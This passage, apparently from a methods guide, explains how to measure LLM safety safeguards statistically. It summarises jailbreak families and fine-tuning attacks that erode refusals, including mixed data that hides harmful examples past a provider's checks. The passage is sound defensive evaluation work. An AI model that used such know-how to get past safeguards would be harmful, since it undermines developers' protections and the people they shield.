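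*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compares public and new prompts in this way. A guard model, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of 145 prompts written for the study. Chance can't explain a gap of 57 points. The public prompts may have been in the guard model's training data, though outsiders can't check. The new prompts also relied on professional-sounding context, while the public ones were openly harmful. This might have made the new prompts harder to recognise even for a guard model that had seen neither set, so the gap may partly reflect difficulty rather than distance from the training data.

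### Testing for a trend

Suppose a developer sorts 1,000 new prompts into five bands of 200 by their distance from the refusal training data, with band 1 the nearest and band 5 the farthest. The table shows two possible outcomes. In case A, the undefended model is equally vulnerable at every distance. In case B, it becomes less vulnerable as distance grows, perhaps because it understands fewer of the prompts.

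| Band | A: undefended successes | A: safeguarded successes | A: relative protection | B: undefended successes | B: safeguarded successes | B: relative protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5 | 95% | 150 | 6 | 96% |
| 2 | 100 | 7 | 93% | 120 | 6 | 95% |
| 3 | 100 | 12 | 88% | 90 | 6 | 93% |
| 4 | 100 | 20 | 80% | 60 | 6 | 90% |
| 5 | 100 | 30 | 70% | 40 | 6 | 85% |

The Cochran–Armitage test checks whether a success rate rises or falls steadily across ordered groups. The tester gives the bands scores d of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. In case A the overall rate on the safeguarded model, p, is 74 in 1,000, or 7.4%, and n is 200 prompts per band:

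T = Σ d × successes = −10 − 7 + 0 + 20 + 60 = 63

variance of T = p(1 − p) × n × Σ d² = 0.074 × 0.926 × 200 × 10 = 137

z = 63 / √137 = 5.4

If distance made no difference, T would average zero, and a z of 5.4 or more in either direction would occur less than once in a million tests. An ordinary chi-square test gives 30.9 on four degrees of freedom. The trend accounts for 29.0 of that (z squared), and the remaining 1.9 is no more than chance would produce, so a straight line describes the rates well.

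The trend test is more sensitive than the chi-square test when attack success changes steadily with distance. If the same rates came from a quarter as many prompts, the trend test would give a p-value of about 0.007 and the chi-square test about 0.10. But the trend test can miss a pattern that rises and then falls. Attack success might peak at middling distances, where a prompt is strange enough to avoid refusal but not too strange for the model to understand.

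In case B, the safeguarded success rate is 3% in every band, so the Cochran–Armitage statistic is zero, but relative protection still falls from 96% to 85%. The tester can test that fall by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of s/u, weighting each band by one over its variance as in the earlier test of relative protection. The slope is 0.33 per band, which means the share of otherwise successful attacks that get past the safeguard grows by about 39% with each band. The standard error is 0.13, giving a z of 2.5 and a p-value of about 0.01. The same method gives a z of 4.9 in case A.

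These calculations treat the 1,000 prompts as independent. If the tester instead rewrites the same 200 requests for each band, resampling whole requests gives a better standard error for the slope.

Having only a few attack families is a more serious problem. Suppose each band contained just one family. The families could differ for many reasons, and even if distance were irrelevant, five families would fall in the predicted order by chance once in 120 times, and four families once in 24 times, or about 4%. A z of 5.4 would be strong evidence that the families differ but much weaker evidence that distance is the reason. The tester needs several families in each band, or versions of each family at several distances.

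### Sieve analysis

Vaccine researchers have a well-developed method, sieve analysis, for testing whether protection depends on a pathogen's type or on its distance from the strain in the vaccine. The name reflects the fact that a vaccine may block some types of virus and let others through, as Peng, Juraska and colleagues (2025) explain in *Vaccine sieve analysis of deep sequencing data using competing risks Cox regression*. The method could also be applied to attacks on language models, but there appears to be no published study that does so.

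Researchers randomly assign people to a vaccine or a placebo, wait to see who becomes infected, and then identify the virus in each case. For each type they compare hazards, where the hazard of a type is the rate at which people who are still uninfected catch it:

efficacy against type j = 1 − hazard of type j with the vaccine / hazard of type j with the placebo

*Estimation and Hypothesis Testing of Strain-Specific Vaccine Efficacy with Missing Strain Types* (Heng, Sun and Gilbert, 2022) estimates this with a Cox model, a standard regression for the time until an event. Each type has its own baseline hazard, which can also vary by region or enrolment period, so a type can become more or less common without distorting the comparison. Vaccination multiplies the hazard of type j by e^αⱼ, so efficacy against that type is 1 − e^αⱼ. αⱼ has the same role as the log ratio in the earlier test of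 relative protection. If all the αⱼ are equal, the vaccine protects equally against every type. The paper provides tests for unordered types and for types with a natural order, such as the number of differences from the vaccine strain.

When distance is continuous, researchers test whether efficacy falls as distance increases. *Quantifying how single dose Ad26.COV2.S vaccine efficacy depends on Spike sequence features* (Magaret, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this for a Covid-19 vaccine trial with more than 40,000 participants, in which overall efficacy was 56% against moderate to severe–critical disease. The researchers obtained virus sequences from 1,224 of the 1,551 people who fell ill. They measured each virus's distance from the vaccine by counting the differences between their spike proteins, giving more weight to chemically larger changes. The table gives the results for Latin America,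 where the viruses varied most.

| Distance from the vaccine strain | Average number of differences | Efficacy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 6 | 69% | 60% to 76% |
| 25th percentile | 8.1 | 64% | 56% to 71% |
| Median | 12.9 | 52% | 44% to 58% |
| 75th percentile | 17.8 | 34% | 19% to 46% |
| 95th percentile | 18.6 | 30% | 13% to 44% |

The decline was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p < 0.001). Distance within the protein's S2 section made no detectable difference to protection (p = 0.78), so the result depended on where the researchers measured distance. Similarly, someone testing a model's safeguards could find no trend with embedding distance but a clear trend with another measure of distance.

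Case counts by lineage suggest that the smooth curve simplifies the pattern. In Latin America, the original "Reference" lineage caused 72 cases in the vaccine group and 196 in the placebo group. Lambda, the most distant lineage, caused 43 and 45. If the two groups were the same size, those counts would imply an efficacy of about 63% against Reference and 4% against Lambda. The same rough calculation gives 64% for Zeta, 33% for Mu and 34% for Gamma, so efficacy seems to fall in three steps rather than steadily.

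Magaret and colleagues link most of the differences they found to Lambda. Efficacy varied with the amino acid at 16 positions in the protein, but 13 of those positions carry mutations typical of Lambda, so it is hard to tell from the trial which of them mattered. Attack families provide similarly limited evidence about the effect of distance from the training data, because each family's unusual features occur together.

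Sieve analysis can also find very little. In *Quantifying how HIV-1 envelope sequence features impact vaccine efficacy*, Juraska, Li and colleagues (2026) tested many features of the virus in a trial of an HIV vaccine whose overall efficacy was only 14.1% (95% interval −22.0% to 39.5%). Efficacy declined with distance at one set of positions, but the corrected p-value was 0.08. At another position, efficacy appeared to be 91.7% against one group of viruses and −7.0% against the rest. The p-value for that difference was 0.0002 before correction and 0.023 after. The researchers still treat the difference as a hypothesis for further study, partly because the position lies outside the part of the virus that the vaccine contains.

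### Which assumptions carry over to attacks

Sieve analysis requires the vaccine and placebo groups to be exposed to each type of virus equally often. Researchers can't observe most exposures, so they rely on random assignment to make the groups comparable. Testing safeguards is much easier because the tester can send identical prompts to a safeguarded and an undefended model. The log records every failure, and the tester can calculate success rates per attempt without a hazard model.

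The assumption fails if attackers choose what to try next. Suppose an attacker tries role-play on each of the 200 invented requests and uses a multi-turn attack only where role-play fails. On the undefended model, role-play succeeds on 160 requests, and multi-turn succeeds on 28 of the other 40, its usual rate of 70%. On the safeguarded model, role-play succeeds on 8, and multi-turn succeeds on about 27 of the other 192, its usual rate of 14%. Comparing the two multi-turn totals, 28 and 27, would give an estimated relative protection of about 4%, when it is really 80%.

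Edlefsen (2012), in *Evaluating the dependence of a non-leaky intervention's partial efficacy*, calls such cases replacement failures, as when a vaccine prevents infection by one type and the person later catches another. Hazards help because they are calculated only over those still at risk. Dividing 28 by 40 and 27 by 192 recovers the rates of 70% and 14%. But the 40 requests on which role-play failed against the undefended model may be unusually hard. If multi-turn attacks succeeded on only 20 of them, the rates would be 50% and 14%, and relative protection would be 72%.

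Leaky protection causes a related problem. In an example from Edlefsen's later work, a leaky vaccine halves everyone's risk per exposure, but 5% of people have a much higher risk than the rest. High-risk people become infected sooner, and more of them are infected in the placebo group. The people still uninfected in the two groups therefore become less alike, and the hazard ratio drifts from 0.50 to 0.53 during the trial. With more frequent exposure, the ratio can rise by as much as 55%. Edlefsen concludes that infection times and types alone can't show whether a vaccine's protection varies between people or between types of virus.

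For attacks on a model, base requests take the place of people. A filter that covers only biology protects biology requests against every attack family, while a filter that rejects encoded text protects every request, but only against encoding attacks. A crossed design, which tests every request with every attack family, can distinguish these two cases. Records of real attacks usually can't, because nobody assigns attackers to requests.

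Testers can also create a false trend by making more attempts per request with far attacks than with near ones, because relative protection can fall as attempts increase. If attacks at every distance succeed 20% of the time on the undefended model and 2% of the time on the safeguarded one, relative protection is 90% with one attempt per request and about 80% with ten.

Sieve analysis also depends on assigning each infection the correct type. One person with HIV can carry many variants, and laboratories sequence more of them in some samples than in others. Peng and colleagues show in simulations that classifying each infection by its raw share of mismatched sequences can badly bias the estimates and make real differences harder to detect. They also give an example in which every infected vaccine recipient carries a few mismatched viruses and no placebo recipient does. If researchers keep only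 the most common variant from each person, that difference disappears. Reducing a multi-turn attack to its main technique could similarly hide a pattern in which each success depended on one unusual message.

Random labelling errors usually make categories look more alike. In case A, the nearest band has a relative protection of 95% and the farthest has 70%. If the tester mistakenly swapped 20% of the prompts between these two bands, the figures would become 90% and 75%. Errors that depend on the outcome could widen or narrow the gap, which is another reason to label attacks before seeing the responses.

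The type of a virus or an attack may also be unknown. Heng and colleagues expected laboratories to fail to sequence the virus in 20% to 30% of placebo cases in Covid-19 trials, and usually in more cases among vaccinated people, who tend to carry less virus. Their method assumes that the chance of a type being unknown doesn't depend on the type itself, after accounting for what is known about the case, such as the amount of virus. A tester who builds the prompts knows every type, but a company that studies real misuse may be least able to classify the newest attacks, which would violate this assumption.

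The most important difference from a vaccine trial is that an attacker can examine a safeguard and redesign the attack before the next attempt. A curve measured on fixed prompts therefore shows protection at each distance only for those prompts, and attackers may find others at the same distance that the safeguard stops less often.

### Training on some attacks and testing on others

A developer can measure the effect of distance more directly by training a safeguard on some attack families and testing it on the rest. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, did this with attacks that leave a harmful request as an unfinished sentence. They sorted the attacks into nine categories by the kind of phrase that prompts the model to continue, and fine-tuned a Llama 3 model to stop and refuse.

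Training the model on three categories of attack did not protect it against most of the others, and several of those became more effective. But distance from the training data can't be the whole explanation, because the training also worked unevenly on the categories it included. Attacks from one category succeeded much less often, while others succeeded about as often as before. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model learned to react to distinctive phrases and overlooked common ones that also appear in harmless text. The same training made a Qwen model more likely to give harmful answers.

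Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, give clearer numbers for a different kind of safeguard, which shifts a model's internal activity towards refusal. They trained an existing method, AlphaSteer, on progressively more attack families, testing it on all six each time. The table shows average StrongReject harmfulness scores rather than success rates, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is better.

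| Families in training | GCG | AutoDAN | GPTFuzz | PAIR | TAP | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 8.8 | 35.8 | 27.1 | 38.5 | 41.3 | 18.8 |
| GCG, AutoDAN | 8.1 | 1.9 | 24.4 | 37.5 | 38.4 | 16.7 |
| GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz | 8.4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 35.7 | 36.7 | 16.4 |
| All six | 8.2 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 6.8 |

Adding AutoDAN to the training cut AutoDAN's score from 35.8 to 1.9, but cut the scores of the four families still held out by only 1 to 3 points. Differences in difficulty between families can't explain this result, because the table gives each family's score before and after it was added to the training. The table provides less evidence about degrees of distance. PAIR and TAP are closely related, but no version was trained on only one of them, which would have shown whether protection carries over to a similar family. The comparison also has no scores without AlphaSteer,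 so it doesn't show whether AlphaSteer gives partial protection against unseen families or none. Chen and colleagues use these results to argue for their own method, which trains on simulated internal states instead of jailbreak examples. They report success rates mostly below 5% for it across the same six families.

Other safeguards show little or no decline. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) presents a defence that selects and rescales some of a model's attention heads, the components that relate one part of a text to another. A version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.44% of attacks on average, compared with 96.58% for one also trained on human-written jailbreaks and optimised strings. A version trained only on the human-written jailbreaks rejected 98.32%. These averages could hide weak protection against one family of attacks. Every version also had an over-refusal rate of about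 10%. A safeguard that refuses anything unusual would protect well at every distance, so a tester should also send harmless prompts disguised in the same ways as the attacks and report how many are refused.

The most striking result of this kind comes from *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), which covers attempts to make a model reveal its hidden instructions. The researchers trained a detector on three of four attack families at a time and tested it on the fourth. On average, it caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks with no false alarms. But the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection, so a detector could get the same score by learning to recognise that collection and flagging everything else.

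*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows that such shortcuts are a real risk. Fomin trained detectors on the internal activity of language models, using 18 data sets of harmful and harmless prompts. The detector for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same data sets, but 0.912 when he held out each data set in turn for testing. The drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points across four models.

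Another classifier could identify a prompt's source data set 96.6% of the time, and between 28% and 44% of the features that mattered most for detection depended on particular data sets. Many of the data sets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so recognising the source was often enough to classify a prompt correctly. Part of the drop in AUC might come from pooling scores from separately trained detectors, but accuracy also fell by 1 to 25 points on the six data sets with official test sets. Testers should therefore hold out entire sources of both harmful and harmless prompts, as well as attack families.

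These studies use different safeguards, attacks and scoring, so they can't establish how common a decline is. They do show that a decline isn't inevitable, and that a finding of no decline is convincing only if the harmless prompts are new too.

To test a particular safeguard, a developer can train it once on every family of attack, then again several times, leaving out a different family each time. Suppose that leaving out encoding raised the number of successful encoding attacks in the invented data from 10 to 25. Relative protection against encoding would fall from 75% to 37.5%. Both versions face the same 200 requests, so the developer can compare them with McNemar's test. If role-play successes also rose sharply, the second version would be weaker in general, not just against encoding. The developer should replace the missing examples with others to keep the amount of training the same,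 and should repeat each training run, because two runs on identical data can also produce different safeguards.

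## Testing protection that must survive further fine-tuning

The attackers considered so far could change only the prompt. Someone who can fine-tune a model can also change its weights, so the adversarial input is now a training set. For each attempt, the tester fine-tunes a copy of the model on one such set, then sends it the base requests in plain form to see whether it still refuses them.

In these tests, the categories are kinds of training data. An attacker who has the weights would use openly harmful data, which pairs harmful requests with answers that comply. A company adapting a model to its own work would use harmless but narrow data, which covers one subject, such as law or engineering. A customer trying to get harmful data past a provider's checks would use mixed data, which hides some harmful examples among harmless ones.

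Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025), in *Accidental Vulnerability*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six data sets and attacked each resulting model with three automated jailbreak methods. The attacks' average success rate was 18.8% before fine-tuning. It rose to 20.4% after training on general harmless data, to between 20.0% and 21.7% after training on each of three narrow data sets, and to 42.5% and 61.7% after training on each of two openly harmful ones.

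The published rates are consistent with 80 requests per attack. If so, the largest rise for any harmless data set, from 13.8% to 18.8%, is only four extra successes (p = 0.39). The experiment gives good evidence that openly harmful data does more damage than harmless data, but not that legal data does more damage than engineering data. Attack success rates for the two openly harmful sets also differ by 19 percentage points, so a tester needs several data sets in each category.

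Measuring relative protection requires an undefended model trained on the same data for comparison. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) provide one in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*. They trained two versions of the Llama 2 7B base model to follow instructions, one with refusal training on about 7,700 harmful prompts and one without. They then fine-tuned both versions on four data sets and recorded how often a judge marked answers to harmful requests as unsafe. The values in the last column come from applying the usual formula to their results.

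| Later fine-tuning data | Unsafe, no refusal training | Unsafe, with refusal training | Relative protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 3.3% | 95% |
| Conversations to summarise | 55.7% | 29.7% | 47% |
| General harmless instructions | 55.3% | 32.3% | 42% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 75.3% | 64.0% | 15% |
| 100 harmless questions in a similar format | 79.0% | 69.7% | 12% |

The runs in the last two rows used the same number of examples and the same training settings, and the harmless questions did about as much damage as the harmful examples. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the harmful examples did much more damage. The runs in the two middle rows used thousands of examples and different settings, so their higher figures don't show that those kinds of data do less damage.

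### Counting training runs instead of responses

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices, and changing it can produce a noticeably different model from the same data. All the responses from one fine-tuned model are affected by the same random choices.

Suppose a tester fine-tunes a model five times on one kind of data and sends each resulting model the 200 base requests. If two responses from the same run have a correlation of 0.05, the earlier correction for repeated attempts applies, with runs in place of requests. It divides the number of responses by the design effect:

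design effect = 1 + (responses per run − 1) × correlation = 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95

The five runs therefore provide about as much information as 91 independent responses (1,000 / 10.95). Sending each model 800 requests would raise that only to 98, while ten runs with 200 requests each would raise it to 183.

The table extends the invented data with five runs on narrow data and five on mixed data. Each figure is the share of the 200 requests that obtained harmful help.

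| Data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 8% | 12% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 16% |
| Mixed | 11% | 18% | 24% | 30% | 37% | 24% |

The right test is a t-test on the ten run averages, which compares the gap with the variation between runs and gives a p-value of about 0.18. A mixed-effects model with a random effect for each run would also take this variation into account. Treating all the responses as independent ignores it, comparing 160 successes with 240 and giving a p-value below 0.00001.

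Detecting a true difference between 16% and 24% with 80% power would take about 21 runs per category, by the earlier sample-size formula. A permutation test that shuffles whole runs between two categories can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.1 with three runs per category, or below 0.008 with five.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much results vary between fine-tuning runs. They fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general data sets from which earlier researchers had removed safety-related questions. They trained each combination of model and data set with five random seeds and tested the model on 440 harmful requests after each of five passes through the data. Fine-tuning made both models substantially more harmful on average. In the most extreme case, Llama complied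 with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, after otherwise identical training.

A nine-point range across five runs suggests a within-run correlation of roughly 0.006, well below the 0.05 in the example. With 440 requests, the design effect would still be about 4. Testing the same fine-tuned model five times also gave different scores, so some of the variation came from randomness in the responses.

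Defences against fine-tuning can be much less stable. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two of them, RepNoise and BECON, under the same attack with three seeds. RepNoise scored 15.7, 44.4 and 36.9 for harmfulness, while BECON's scores ranged from 24.6 to 27.5, so RepNoise did better with the first seed and worse with the other two. If these scores are percentages of harmful answers, the correlation for RepNoise is about 0.1, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

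The original RepNoise paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), acknowledges this sensitivity. At the same learning rate, the defence held for three passes through the harmful data with one seed but failed within one pass with another. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of an identical defence refused 20% and 40% of requests after the attack, a difference of only two responses. The paper declines to rank the methods it tested.

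### Giving each kind of data the same effort

Fraser and colleagues point out that if two data sets differ in size, training for the same number of passes gives one model more training steps. They therefore used 14,624 examples from each. But the examples in one set were longer, so the model trained on it saw more tokens. When the researchers repeated part of the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, a run on that set cost $37.95 and a run on the other cost $17.42. A tester should record the number of examples, steps and tokens for each data set, and state which of these were equal.

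Pandey and colleagues instead stopped each run when the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the training text, reached 1.3. This equalises how well each model fits its data, but not the attacker's effort. If a data set is easy to predict, training may stop before the model has changed much.

Measuring harmfulness throughout training avoids choosing a single stopping point. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, applied six defences to four open models. They fine-tuned each defended model, along with undefended models, on openly harmful data at three learning rates, which control how far each step moves the weights, and measured harmfulness at 21 points in each run.

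In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so the defences lowered the final score by at most 2.5%. Each run used a single seed, which is too few to rank the defences, but chance can't plausibly explain an increase in every run. A tester would need similar curves for each kind of data to compare them.

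The best learning rate may also differ between kinds of data, so a single fixed rate could favour one kind. *TamperBench* therefore tries 40 combinations of settings for each model and each type of fine-tuning, and reports the most harmful result. Across its 21 models, six types of openly harmful fine-tuning had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

Results for a defence called CRL show why the type of data matters. Without added defences, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.85 on average after malicious attacks and 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning. With CRL, it scored 0.85 and 0.26. By the formula for relative protection, CRL gave no protection against the malicious attacks and 26% against harmless fine-tuning. Without repeated runs, though, the 26% could partly reflect chance.

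The worst of 40 results also overstates the harm from a typical setting. If 40 settings were equally effective and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would be about 0.2 above the average. An attacker can keep the most harmful model, so the maximum is a reasonable measure of what 40 attempts can achieve, provided the tester checks that model on new requests. A company adapting a model to its own work would not search for the most harmful settings, so to estimate its risk, the tester should choose settings that suit the task and repeat them with several seeds.

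*TamperBench* also includes a mixed-data attack with short training and only 2% harmful examples. After the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against this attack, Booster cut the score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Full-strength attacks still reached at least 0.82. Because the attacks differed in both training length and the share of harmful data, the comparison doesn't show which difference defeated the defence.

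### Checking that the model still works

A model that produces nonsense gives no harmful help, and a tester could mistake that for protection. The tester should therefore measure performance on ordinary questions before and after adding the defence, and again after the attack.

In *TamperBench*, a defence called TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12. But before any attack, the defended model answered only 18% of questions correctly on a general test, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Some answers were marked wrong only because of their format, but accuracy was still only 24% under more lenient grading. Similarly, Zloczower and colleagues found that one defence kept the harmfulness score of a model called Zephyr below 0.07 throughout training, but the model's accuracy at release was 43%, compared with 66% without the defence.

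The attack can also damage the model. When *TamperBench* searched only for the highest harmfulness score, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 59% to 18%. Its main results therefore exclude any attack that lowers a model's accuracy by more than 10% of the original value. This limit is hard to apply precisely because *TamperBench* measured accuracy on 560 questions. For a model that scores 45%, the limit allows a drop of 4.5 points, but the 95% margin of error on a single score is about 4 points.

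A low harmfulness score can also come from weak answers. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model scored 0.76 and the 8B version scored 0.84, but they refused about equally often (12% and 10%). The smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing. As with prompt attacks, the tester should therefore count refusals separately from other failures.

Some defences deliberately make a model lose its abilities if someone trains it on harmful data. The same loss after harmless, narrow training would hurt legitimate users, so the tester should also check, for example, whether a model trained on questions about law has become better at answering them.

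### Similarity to the refusal training data

Hsiung and colleagues mainly tested whether refusals wear off faster when later training data resembles the refusal training data. For each later data set, they ranked their refusal examples by average cosine similarity to it and trained separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar ones and a random selection, using either 1,000 or 5,000 examples each time. They then fine-tuned each model on the later data set.

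They report that low similarity reduced the rate of unsafe answers by up to 10.33 percentage points. This figure matches the result for Llama-2-13B after training on conversation summaries, where the rate was 80.33% with the most similar refusal examples and 70.00% with the least similar. Some of their other results show larger gaps, including one of 20 points on Gemma-2-2B.

The high-similarity version was less safe in 31 of 32 comparisons, by an average of 6.0 points. The comparisons covered four models, four later data sets and two sample sizes, with no added defence during fine-tuning. But the high-similarity version was already an average of 4.5 points less safe before the later fine-tuning, so most of the final gap may come from less effective initial refusal training rather than faster loss of refusals. On Llama-2-7B, where the two versions started almost equal, the average final gap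 was only 2.6 points.

Hsiung and colleagues report no repeated runs, and a difference of 2.6 points is small compared with the nine-point range that Fraser and colleagues found between seeds. The random selections also sometimes gave results outside the range of the high-similarity and low-similarity selections. For example, after training on 1,000 refusal examples and general harmless instructions, Llama-2-7B gave unsafe answers 56% of the time with the random selection, 48% with high similarity and 45% with low similarity.

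The experiment also did not vary similarity independently of content. Choosing different refusal examples can change their subjects, length, format and variety. If the most similar examples covered fewer kinds of harm, for instance, the model would learn to refuse a narrower range of harmful requests, regardless of the later fine-tuning data.

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on the same questions with either the original answers or answers the model had written itself. The model's own answers did much less damage, which suggests that unfamiliar answers matter more than fine-tuning itself. This does not contradict Hsiung and colleagues' hypothesis, because data can resemble a model's usual answers without resembling its refusal examples. Their hypothesis is also compatible with the idea that protection is weaker against prompts unlike the refusal training data, since that idea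 concerns prompts sent to a model whose weights stay fixed.

In a cleaner test, the tester would write each refusal example in two formats, one close to the later fine-tuning data and one far from it, while keeping the harmful request and the refusal the same. The tester would train several models on each version, confirm that they all refuse equally often, and then fine-tune them on the same data. A difference in refusal rates between the two groups after fine-tuning would be much stronger evidence that similarity in format affects how long refusals last.

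## What a test result allows one to claim

In the invented data set, role-play and translation attacks each succeeded against the safeguarded model on 8 of 200 requests. Finding no significant difference does not show that the two families succeed equally often, since counts this close would not be surprising if the true rates were 3% and 5%. *Making 'null effects' informative* points out that no statistical procedure can confirm that a difference is exactly zero, so even a larger study could only show that the difference is smaller than some stated amount.

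### Showing that two rates are close

An equivalence test starts with a margin, the largest difference the tester is willing to ignore. The usual method, two one-sided tests, has a null hypothesis for each direction, that the true difference in that direction is at least as large as the margin. If the tester can reject both at the 5% level, they can claim that the rates differ by less than the margin. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin on both sides. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% at one end.

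For role-play and translation, treating the two sets of results as independent gives

standard error = √(0.04 × 0.96/200 + 0.04 × 0.96/200) = 1.96 points

90% interval = 0 ± 1.645 × 1.96 = −3.2 to +3.2 points

The data therefore support equality within 5 points (p = 0.005) but not within 3 (p = 0.06).

Because both families were tested on the same requests, a paired interval is the better choice. The Bonett–Price method gives ±3.5 points if role-play and translation succeeded on entirely different requests, and ±1.2 if they succeeded on the same eight. If they both succeeded on at least three of the same requests, the paired interval would support a claim of equality within 3 points.

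The overlap also determines how much an attacker gains by trying both families. If both broke the same eight requests, the attacker succeeds on 4% of the requests, but if they broke different ones, the attacker succeeds on 8%. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found that models with equal totals often differ in this way. The study made 1,707 comparisons between language models and compressed versions that need less memory. The two versions had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those, the sets of questions they answered correctly differed.

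If two families have the same true rate, the number of shared requests needed for an 80% chance of showing it is roughly

n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d / m²

where d is the share of requests on which the two families have different results and m is the margin. If d is 8%, as it would be with no overlap, a margin of 3 points takes about 760 requests and a margin of 1 point about 6,850. Singh gives the same formula with 0.84 in place of 1.28. That value allows for an unlucky estimate on one side only, and when the true difference is zero the estimate can stray in either direction, so Singh's published sample sizes give about a 60% chance of success instead of the stated 80%.

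### Choosing the margin

If the margin is wide enough, almost any two success rates can be reported as equivalent. The gap between the role-play and multi-turn success rates, 4% and 14%, has a 90% interval of about 5 to 15 points, so a tester who set the margin at 15 could report the two rates as equivalent. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the margin in advance, based on the smallest effect that would matter. For a safeguard, that could be the smallest gap that would make the developer delay a release or retrain the model.

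*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares eight models from one group on a measure called fidelity deviation. It justifies a margin of 5 points on the grounds that the gap between this group and a high-fidelity group was far larger, at 30 to 48 points. But a difference that is small by that comparison can still matter. A 5-point margin would treat success rates of 1% and 5.9% as equal, although the second attack succeeds almost six times as often.

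A margin set as a ratio avoids this problem. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) cites the rule for generic drugs, which requires the 90% interval for the ratio of the generic's level in the body to the original's to lie between 0.80 and 1.25. A tester can compare relative protection the same way. Of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, 10% of those using translation and 5% of those using role-play get past the safeguard. The ratio is 2, with a 90% interval from about 0.9 to 4.5. That interval includes 1, so the data do not show a difference, but it extends far beyond any reasonable margin. The tester can claim that the two residual success rates are within 5 points of each other, but not that the safeguard's relative protection is equal.

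Another option is to report the smallest margin that the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, does this to avoid choosing a threshold. The smallest margin for role-play and translation is 3.2 points. Reporting it prevents a tester from choosing a convenient margin after seeing the results, but readers still have to decide whether 3.2 points is small enough.

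### Equality among several families

To claim that several families are all equal within a margin, the tester has to show that every pair is. Each pair can be tested at the full 5% level, because a false claim would require every test to pass, including the test of a pair that differs by more than the margin. Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and Berger and Hsu applied it to drug approval in *Bioequivalence trials, intersection-union tests and equivalence confidence sets*. For example, a generic drug may have to match the original on both total exposure and peak concentration. *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing* (Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard practice of checking the interval for each measure in turn.

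With a 5-point margin, the invented data do not support such a claim for all four families, because multi-turn differs too much from the rest. The other three pass, with p-values of 0.005 for role-play against translation and about 0.03 for encoding against either of them. A claim about those three families would be valid if the tester had planned it from the start.

A tester who instead checks every pair and reports whichever ones pass needs a stricter threshold. *Familywise Error Control for Mean Equivalence Tests* (2020) builds on a correction that divides 0.05 by k²/4, where k is the number of groups. Here the groups are the four families, so the threshold is 0.0125, and only the pair of role-play and translation meets it.

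### When a real difference is too small to matter

With enough data, a trivial gap becomes statistically significant. Suppose a tester made 20,000 attempts with each of two families and found success rates of 4.0% and 4.6%. The p-value would be about 0.003, but the 90% interval for the gap would run from 0.3 to 0.9 points. The tester could truthfully report that the rates differ and that they are equal to within one point.

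In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did detectably better in one language than in the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the study's 10-point margin. A gap of that size may be unimportant for puzzles. But if a safeguard lets through 4% of attacks in one category and 4.8 points more in another, attacks in the second category succeed more than twice as often.

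A tester can also show that a difference is large enough to matter by testing it against the smallest important gap rather than zero. *Ready to ROC*, a tutorial on statistical power, calls this minimum-effect testing. The 95% interval for the gap between encoding and multi-turn, calculated earlier, runs from about 4 to 14 points. If the smallest important gap is 3 points, the tester can conclude that the difference matters. If it is 5 points, the result is inconclusive because the interval extends below 5.

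### A limit on the worst family

A safeguard can protect equally against every family of attacks and still protect poorly, for example by letting through 60% of the attacks in each one. Before a release, it is therefore often more useful for a developer to show that no family succeeds more than a stated share of the time.

For each family, the tester calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that the data do not rule out at the 5% level. The table gives exact bounds for the invented data.

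| Attack family | Successes in 200 | 95% upper bound | Upper bound if all four must hold at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 8 | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Translation | 8 | 7.1% | 8.3% |
| Encoding | 10 | 8.3% | 9.6% |
| Multi-turn | 28 | 18.7% | 20.5% |

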